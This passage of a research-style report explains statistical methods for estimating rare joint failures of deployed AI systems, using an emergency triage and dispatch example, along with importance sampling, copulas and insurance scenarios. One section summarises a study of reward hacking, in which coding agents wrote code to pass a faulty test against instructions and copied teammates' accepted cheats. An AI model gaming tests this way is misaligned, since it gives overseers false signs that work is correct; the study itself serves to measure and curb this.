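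The operator can remove this effect by ranking each day only against other days under the same version. Here, that would reduce the expected number of joint exceedances at the 5 percent level to 25, the number expected under independence. But the 5 percent level would then correspond to a different severity in each version, so the operator would have to estimate separately how bad the current version's worst days are.

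Statisticians handle gradual change by letting the tail vary over time. In one type of model, extreme values become more or less frequent but the tail index stays constant. In another, the tail index or the strength of dependence follows a smooth curve, or changes with a measured condition such as temperature. Estimates for each day draw on data from neighbouring days, which are assumed to be similar. That assumption is plausible for rainfall in a slowly warming climate, but an update can change an AI system's behaviour overnight. A smooth curve would then mix data from the last days of the old version with data from the first days of the new one.

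A model with a separate multiplier for each version fits updates better. The joint rate is q(p) in a reference version and m × q(p) in every other version, where each version has its own m but all share the same η. The operator can then estimate η from all 80 joint exceedances and m from the current version's 10. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the 95 percent interval widens only from a factor of 3.9 either way to about 4.4.

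This drawback is small, but only if η is the same in every version, which the data can hardly test. With 10 joint exceedances per version, two estimates of η would have to differ by about 0.66 to be statistically distinguishable, which is more than the distance from independence (η = 0.5) to asymptotic dependence (η = 1).

One compromise lets η vary between versions but assumes the values cluster around a common average. If they typically differ from that average by 0.1, and the average is well estimated, the best combined estimate gives a version's own data only about 15 percent of the weight. Most of the information about a new version would therefore come from its predecessors.

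Pooling data from before and after an update is easiest to defend when the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, as some changes to the display do. For other updates, the operator can run both versions on the same stored reports. If the same reports get the highest scores and the joint counts agree at several levels, there is some reason to pool. Similar average accuracy is weak evidence for pooling because the average mostly reflects ordinary reports, and a newly trained model could match it while giving the highest scores to different reports. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system may change substantially between 2022 and 2026 while keeping its brand, so the product's name is no guide either.

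Wider use adds less information about the joint rate than the number of service-days suggests. With 200 regions running, a version accumulates 1,250 service-days in about six days, and a version that lasts three months should have about 146 joint exceedances. But three months contain at most one flu season, which every region experiences at about the same time. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models repeatedly as new evaluations and incidents come in, because AI data are sparse and the systems change quickly. Updating the joint rate is difficult because it requires deciding how much of the old evidence still applies after each change.

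### Withdrawal after a near miss

On 9 November 2026, the Japanese city of Toyooka began a trial of a driverless bus. The bus hit a stone wall at 11:31 that morning. No one was injured, and the city suspended the service until an investigation could show it was safe.

Stopping after the crash was sensible, but it ended the record immediately after an accident, which makes the raw rate look very high, at one crash in less than a day. Suppose many towns run such trials, each town stops at its first crash, and the true rate is 1 crash in 1,000 service-days. If each town divides its one crash by the number of days it ran, the average of these estimates is nearly seven times the true rate. Dividing the total crashes by the total days across all towns avoids most of this bias.

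The bias goes the other way if an analyst looks only at the services that are still running. Suppose the operator's 10,000 service-days consist of 50 days in each of 200 regions, all with the same joint rate of 0.8 percent at the 5 percent level. About 66 regions will have at least one joint exceedance. If those regions drop the model and the operator keeps only the records of the other 134, it has 6,700 service-days with no joint exceedance. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 0.045 percent for the joint rate, about one-eighteenth of the true rate. The remaining regions avoided joint exceedances only by chance, so the operator has to keep the data from the regions that left.

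Staff interventions on bad days can also distort the estimate of η. Suppose η is 0.75 when the model is always in charge, and staff take over dispatch on half of the days when triage passes its 1 percent level. If dispatch then goes well, half of the worst joint days disappear from the record, while most of the milder ones remain. The Hill estimate falls to about 0.65, and the extrapolated rate of joint failures at the 1-in-2,000 level falls from 1.3 to just over 0.4 a year. The true rate is about 0.6 while staff keep intervening, but it returns to 1.3 if they stop, perhaps because a large emergency leaves nobody free to take over.

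### Who uses the system

A cautious developer will probably start with well-staffed hospitals and straightforward cases. That lowers the rate of each failure on its own, and it can lower the joint rate even more.

In the earlier example, the 1 report in 1,000 that confused the model caused nearly all the joint failures, but only about five in six of each service's failures. If pilot hospitals send only 1 confusing report in 5,000, each service's failure rate falls from 6 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a factor of three. The joint rate falls from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 20,000, a factor of five. An operator who multiplied the pilot's joint rate by three, to match the change in the single rates, would still underestimate the rate at ordinary hospitals.

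Choosing hard cases has the opposite effect. If hospitals turn to the model only when their own staff are overwhelmed, the record will contain more joint failures than ordinary use would produce.

The operator must also count only the days on which both services used the model, because a joint failure was possible only on those days. If 4,000 of the 10,000 service-days had triage but no automated dispatch, all 80 joint exceedances occurred in the other 6,000, and the joint rate on those days was 1.3 percent rather than 0.8 percent.

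### Reporting some of the failures

Incomplete reporting lowers the count of joint failures if each harm is reported separately. A hospital might report a misjudged patient to a medical regulator while the ambulance service records a late arrival, and nobody connects the two.

Selective reporting can also make the harms look more closely linked than they are. Suppose the press reports half of the operator's 80 double failures, because they are dramatic, but only one in twenty of the other 420 days of bad triage. It would report 40 double failures and 21 triage failures alone, so dispatch would seem to fail on 66 percent of bad triage days instead of 16 percent. Knowing the number of uses would not correct this error, because that number cancels out of the percentage while the difference in reporting rates remains.

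A database that contains every failure can still mislead if it omits the days without any. Such a database would hold 420 days with only a triage failure, 420 with only a dispatch failure, and 80 with both. In it, dispatch fails on 16 percent of the days with a triage failure and on all of the days without one. An analyst who calculated a correlation from these entries would conclude that each failure makes the other less likely, although in the full record each failure is more common on days when the other occurs.

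Selective reporting does little damage if the selection rule is known and exposure is fully reported. If an operator reported every day beyond the 5 percent level for either score, along with the total number of service-days, a regulator could obtain the count of 80 and estimate η, because the milder days affect the calculation only through their number.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

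Deployment also affects how closely failures are linked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass the tests and let them report tasks they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

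All the agents used the same model weights. When they worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

In these figures, the joint rate can rise much more than the single rate. If two agents worked separately and cheated independently, both would cheat about 0.5 percent of the time. If the second agent instead begins by reading the first one's submission, and the system has accepted any cheat in it, both cheat about 6.6 percent of the time. That is roughly 13 times as often, while the second agent's own rate of cheating rises only from 7 to about 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from different experiments, and two agents given the same problem would probably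 not be fully independent even if they worked separately.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours without being told whether the system had accepted it. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because cheating was easier on some problems, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. Experiments that varied what agents saw provide stronger evidence of a causal effect. For one model, GPT-4.1, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent.

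Small changes in the design had large effects. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached 12 percent after three rounds, versus 30 percent without warnings. Having another AI review the code was less effective. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

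On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating on a programming test is also far from a severe harm, and because Vaid scored it as yes or no, the data cannot be used to estimate η. They do show that a record from isolated agents may be almost useless for estimating how often the same agents fail together once they share their work. If the operator lets the dispatch model read the triage model's notes, the data from earlier service-days come from a system with different dependence, even if neither model has changed.

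### Finance has these problems too

A defender of the methods could reply that markets have never been stable either. Banks change their business, regulators respond to crises, and traders react to each other. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous risk*, distinguish between shocks from outside the financial system and shocks that the system generates and amplifies. They argue that the second kind does the most damage, and cite the 1987 stock market crash, the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund LTCM, and the dollar's collapse against the yen later that year. Danielsson (2024), in *Endogenous Risk*, compares the two kinds of risk to roulette, where a player cannot affect the outcome, and poker, where players can.

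Estimates of risk can change the risk. In a model from *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions help determine the actual risk. *Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks* (2021) describes a related feedback that arises because banks use past data to estimate the risk and correlation of their investments. If calm years lower every bank's estimates, the banks may all borrow more at the same time. The operator could similarly reduce spare ambulances after a quiet year.

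The reply is correct that instability does not make these methods useless, but it partly concedes that instability is a serious problem in finance too. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that authorities relying on historical outcomes will probably be seriously misled about how the financial system behaves under stress. Financial data can also have selection problems. Zhong's 12 companies all had nearly thirty years of returns, so the sample could not include any company that failed early in that period.

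Financial data and AI incident data differ mostly in degree. Markets usually keep producing prices in a crisis, whereas an AI service may shut down after its first serious accident. Two banks rarely overhaul their lending at the same time, but an update can replace the model in all 200 regions overnight. Financial data also include several crises, so analysts have some chance to see how dependence in a crisis differs from dependence in normal times. The AI operator may have no severe joint failure to learn from.

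The operator can at least run last year's emergency reports through this year's model, whereas nobody can rerun the 1998 crisis with today's banks. Such a replay would show how the new model scores the old cases, but not how hospital staff would have responded to its decisions.

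## Estimates and bounds that need less extrapolation

The operator's estimate of 1.3 joint failures a year depends on a power law, a stable model and severity scores that track the harms. Other methods replace some of these assumptions with different ones, and bounds need the fewest assumptions.

### Bounds on the joint rate

If the triage and dispatch failures have probabilities a and b, the joint probability is at most the smaller of a and b. It is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that number is negative. At the 1-in-2,000 level, the joint rate can therefore be anything from zero to 36.5 a year in 200 regions, which is the earlier ceiling.

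Further assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption | Joint failures a year |
|---|---|
| None about dependence | 0 to 36.5 |
| 10,000 independent days without a joint failure | 0 to 22 |
| Scores not negatively associated, and conditional chance no higher than at the 5% level | 0.018 to 5.8 |
| Power law, with the 95% interval for η | 0.22 to 3.8 |

The third row replaces the power law with a weaker assumption, that beyond the 5 percent level the chance of bad dispatch on a bad triage day does not rise above the 16 percent observed there. Allowing for sampling error in the 16 percent raises the upper end from 5.8 to about 7. In the earlier example of a model that misreads outdated messages, this bound would have held at the 1-in-2,000 level, where the true conditional chance was 9.2 percent, but failed at the 1-in-20,000 level, where that chance was 60 percent.

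An operator can lower the ceiling in the first row without knowing how often severe dispatch failures coincide with bad triage. If a separate address check prevents nine out of ten severe dispatch failures, the ceiling falls to 3.65 a year. The operator still has to show that the check works this well, which by the 3/n rule takes 60,000 service-days without a severe dispatch failure, or ten months in 200 regions.

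The ceiling is uncertain if the severe level is a fixed score rather than a probability. Suppose triage and dispatch each passed their severe scores on five of the 10,000 days. At 95 percent confidence, the rate for each could be as high as about 12 in 10,000, which would put the ceiling at 85 a year.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

An operator with access to the model can also produce rare failures deliberately. Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, called the proposal, that fails often. It then weights each failure by its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the proposal.

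For example, suppose a deployed model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 1 time in 10,000, and the proposal does so 1 time in 5. An analyst who draws 500 samples from the deployed model will probably see no harmful replies, but 500 samples from the proposal will include about 100. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the proposal, which averages 1/2,000 here. The weights add up to about 100/2,000, and dividing that by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

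This estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the deployed model can. It needs no assumption about the tail's shape, but a poor proposal can make it very noisy.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used proposals built by activation steering to estimate how often five open-weight models answer harmful requests. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. With 500 samples per request, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needed.

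Such probabilities are easy to miss in a standard test. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore supports the method for probabilities down to roughly 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those.

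Small changes in wording also had large effects. Another model rephrased the requests in ways that were not meant to defeat safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often a service that receives many versions of it will give harmful answers.

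Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from statistical physics that needs no separate unsafe model. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a score for the output, and favour outputs with high scores by multiplying their probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.
2. Sample from this tilted distribution by repeatedly cutting an output at a random point, letting the model rewrite the rest, and accepting or rejecting the change.
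3. Repeat with several strengths of tilt, then combine the samples and reweight them to recover the original distribution.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests its method on a small model that writes children's stories, scoring each story by how hard it is to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study outputs that occur an estimated once in a hundred trillion samples. Doubling the number of sampling steps changed some of the far-tail estimates by nearly 100%, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

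Many of the stories that scored as hardest to read consisted largely of one repeated syllable, because the readability formula counts letters per word and a very long nonsense word scores high. An operator who searched for extreme triage scores could similarly find outputs that score as severe but would not endanger a patient. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the harm. If the harm is almost always absent, Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smooth proxy, which brings back the problem of finding a good severity score.

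An analyst can also mix the deployed model's scores for each possible next word with those of a less safety-trained variant, measure the failure rate for mixtures in which failures are common, and extrapolate to the deployed model alone. Suppose failures occur 10 percent of the time when the deployed model has half the weight in the mixture, and 1 percent of the time when it has 70 percent. If the logarithm of the failure rate falls linearly as that weight increases, the deployed model alone fails about 1 time in 3,200.

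This method extrapolates to a safer model instead of to more severe events, and it again assumes a straight line. That assumption can fail if the two models go wrong in different ways. If the variant often gives dangerous drug doses but the deployed model's rare failures are mostly missed allergies, the trend will reflect the dosing errors and leave out most of the deployed model's risk.

### How the methods compare

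Wu and Hilton (2025) made an earlier comparison on a simpler task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random inputs lead very small models, which always choose the most likely next token, to output a particular token. The true frequency was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the token, did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

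ARC, the research organisation behind the work, still finds activation methods promising because the inputs that trigger some failures are practically impossible to find. Its example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A rare defect in a medical model could be similarly hard to trigger, although there would be less reason to treat that model's outputs as random.

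Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, because an estimate of zero would otherwise have received an infinite penalty. An operator could not make this adjustment, because it requires the probabilities the operator is trying to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the main activation method tended to overestimate.

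They also proposed a new activation method, which breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older activation method did better because it mostly erred by overestimating. People writing a safety case might reasonably prefer the older method, but an estimate that is too high by an unknown amount is of little help in deciding between two designs.

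### What a two-harm version would need

These methods estimate one harm at a time, so to estimate joint failures the operator would again have to run both tasks on the same real emergency reports.

It would also need a proposal that makes the kind of mistake whose rate is being estimated. Steering a model away from refusals makes it answer harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect that to make it misread a blood test. If the operator has enough reports that the model misjudged, it could build the steering vector from those instead.

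A joint failure's weight is the product of two ratios, one for the triage output and one for the dispatch output. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations, with one ratio per turn and a simulated user between turns. The operator's simulation would have to include hospital staff and the supply of free ambulances. Multiplying ratios also makes the estimate noisier. If reweighting for each task alone reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 100, and the two ratios vary independently, reweighting for both reduces it to about 10.

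Samples drawn for triage failures alone can give a poor estimate of how often joint failures occur, even though every joint failure is also a triage failure. If the proposal produced triage failures in their natural proportions, the share with a dispatch failure would estimate the conditional chance directly. At the extrapolated 3.4 percent, 500 triage failures would include about 17 joint ones. But a steered model may mostly make one kind of triage mistake and rarely make the kind that also causes a dispatch failure. In that case, the estimate would usually be too low and occasionally much too high.

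Reuse is even riskier if the operator widens the definition of failure, for example to count either harm. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested this with toxic stories by drawing samples for a strict definition of toxicity and reusing them for a looser one. Two proposal-based methods then gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

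Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through each batch of outputs, copies the beginnings that look likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Each remaining output has a weight that keeps the total correct. Averaged over repeated runs, three of its four versions were within about 2 percent of the reference value for the looser definition, and the fourth was within 14 percent. But in a similar test on another prompt, the spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself, so an operator who ran the method once could be far off.

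For now, the most practical use of importance sampling is probably to improve the report scores described earlier. It could distinguish many of the small elicitation probabilities that ordinary sampling estimates as zero, which would give the operator better ranks for estimating η and better products of the two probabilities.

### The beta-factor model

Importance sampling cannot reveal a defect that no test report triggers. Reliability engineers often allow for such causes with the beta-factor model, which they developed for redundant parts such as two pumps or two sensors. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable both parts, while the rest occur independently. If each part fails with probability Q, then

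P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

At the 1-in-2,000 level, Q is 0.0005. With β = 0.05, the common-cause term is 0.000025 and the independent term is about 0.0000002. Their sum gives 1.8 joint failures a year in 200 regions, nearly all from common causes. With β = 0.01 the model gives 0.4 a year, and with β = 0.1 it gives 3.7.

The result is almost proportional to β, so the difficulty is choosing β. Engineers without their own data often use values between 1 and 10 percent for hardware, but no comparable range exists for two tasks that share an AI model.

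The operator could estimate β from its 80 joint exceedances at the 5 percent level. Setting Q = 0.05 and the joint probability to 0.008 gives β = 0.12, and the model then predicts 4.4 joint failures a year at the 1-in-2,000 level. This is higher than the power-law estimate of 1.3 because a constant β keeps the conditional chance from falling below 12 percent. Using a constant β therefore assumes what extreme value theory calls asymptotic dependence.

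That assumption is cautious if ordinary difficulties cause most joint failures, since their share should shrink at more severe levels, but not if a rare defect becomes the main cause at those levels. In the outdated-messages example, the β that fits at the 1-in-20,000 level is about 0.6.

When the operator can name a common cause, it can do better by separately estimating how often that cause occurs and how often both services fail when it does. For the first, hospitals may have years of message logs from before the AI model existed. For the second, the operator can test the model's response by giving it outdated messages.

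### Borrowed distributions and copulas

Perrier models a whole process by joining the borrowed distributions for its stages with copulas, which describe how the stages depend on each other. Simulating the process many times then gives the distribution of total losses, with and without AI.

Perrier suggests several copula families, including the Gaussian, Clayton and Gumbel. The choice strongly affects the joint rate. Each copula in the next table has one parameter, set so that the model gives exactly 80 joint exceedances in 10,000 days at the 5 percent level.

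| Copula | Joint failures a year at the 1-in-2,000 level |
|---|---|
| Clayton | 0.07 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 |
| Gumbel | 4.3 |

The highest estimate is about 65 times the lowest, although all three models fit the operator's count. The Clayton copula, in its usual form, links low scores more strongly than high ones, and the Gumbel copula does the opposite.

If the operator would accept the service at 4.3 joint failures a year, the choice among these three families doesn't affect that decision, though all three could still fail to account for a rare common cause.

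### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers face a version of the same problem, which they call accumulation risk, because one faulty AI model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible sources, including an outage at a large cloud company, a security flaw common to most AI agents, and a court ruling that expands liability. Three model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could spread widely.

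Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to write formal catastrophe scenarios for AI, as they already do for cyberattacks. For each scenario, modellers would define an event, trace how losses spread, and estimate the loss insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years. For now, insurers mostly limit their exposure by excluding failures of upstream model providers or capping policies at tens of millions of dollars.

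A scenario can help estimate the size of a loss. For the running example, an insurer could suppose that a bad update disables triage and dispatch in all 200 regions for six hours, then use ordinary call volumes to estimate how many patients would wait too long. But there is no loss history from which to estimate how often such an update will occur. If one expert expects it once in 20 years and another once in 500, such updates would contribute an average of 10 regional joint failures a year by the first estimate and 0.4 by the second. The first figure is almost eight times the operator's extrapolated rate, and the second is less than a third of it.

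In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used public documents to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found the same gap in the market, as none of the products covered losses across many policyholders from one model provider's failure. They argue that shared arrangements such as reinsurance pools will become plausible only after insurers have more incident data and loss experience. Catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a defined event occurs, lack an accepted trigger for AI, partly because the length of an outage may not reflect the size of the losses it causes.

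Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have managed with little data before. They say insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s, with help from dedicated engineers and extensive plant inspections. They also propose using performance tests as a partial substitute for claims data. The nuclear example is a reasonable argument for inspecting AI systems closely. However, nuclear plants change slowly, and Trout and colleagues themselves say that AI moves too fast for actuarial models to keep up.

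Scenarios are therefore most useful for deciding how much loss an organisation could survive. The operator could use one to check whether neighbouring dispatch centres could handle 200 simultaneous failures, without anyone having to agree on how often that will happen.

### A worked report for the running example

Suppose the operator must report to a regulator on joint failures at the 1-in-2,000 level. A single number would hide which parts of the estimate come from data and which from assumptions, so the operator reports the two separately.

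The operator first lists known common causes, such as outdated messages. Message logs cover 100,000 region-days, many from before the model was introduced, and outdated messages appear on three of them. When the operator feeds similar messages to the current model, both services fail every time. The allowance for this cause is therefore 3 joint failures per 100,000 region-days, or 2.2 a year. Because this rate rests on three events, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 6.4 a year. The operator also confirms that none of the 80 joint exceedances involved an outdated message, to avoid counting this cause twice.

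| Item | Joint failures a year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated rate | 1.3 | Power law with η = 0.75; scores track the harms; model unchanged |
| 95% sampling interval | 0.22 to 3.8 | The same, with independent days |
| Allowance for outdated messages | 2.2 (0.45 to 6.4) | Past logs represent future messages; tests match real failures |
| Upper limit from the clean record | 22 | Independent days; model unchanged |
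| Ceiling from the single rates | 36.5 | Each score passes its severe level on 1 day in 2,000 |

If bad days tend to come in pairs, the sampling interval widens to 0.08–5.4. The extrapolated rate and the allowance add up to about 3.4 a year. That sum excludes common causes the operator has not thought of. Only the bounds in the last two rows cover those.

The report should also give the model version, the 73,000 service-days a year that the rates apply to, and the largest number of regions that could fail together, which a yearly average does not show. The operator has to repeat the message tests after each model update.

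The regulator's limit determines how much of the table it needs. If it tolerates 50 joint failures a year, the ceiling is enough to decide without the extrapolation. If it tolerates only one, the operator's own central estimate is too high. If it tolerates ten, the clean record alone is not enough, because it cannot rule out 22 a year. The decision then depends on whether the regulator accepts the power law and believes that the list of common causes is nearly complete.
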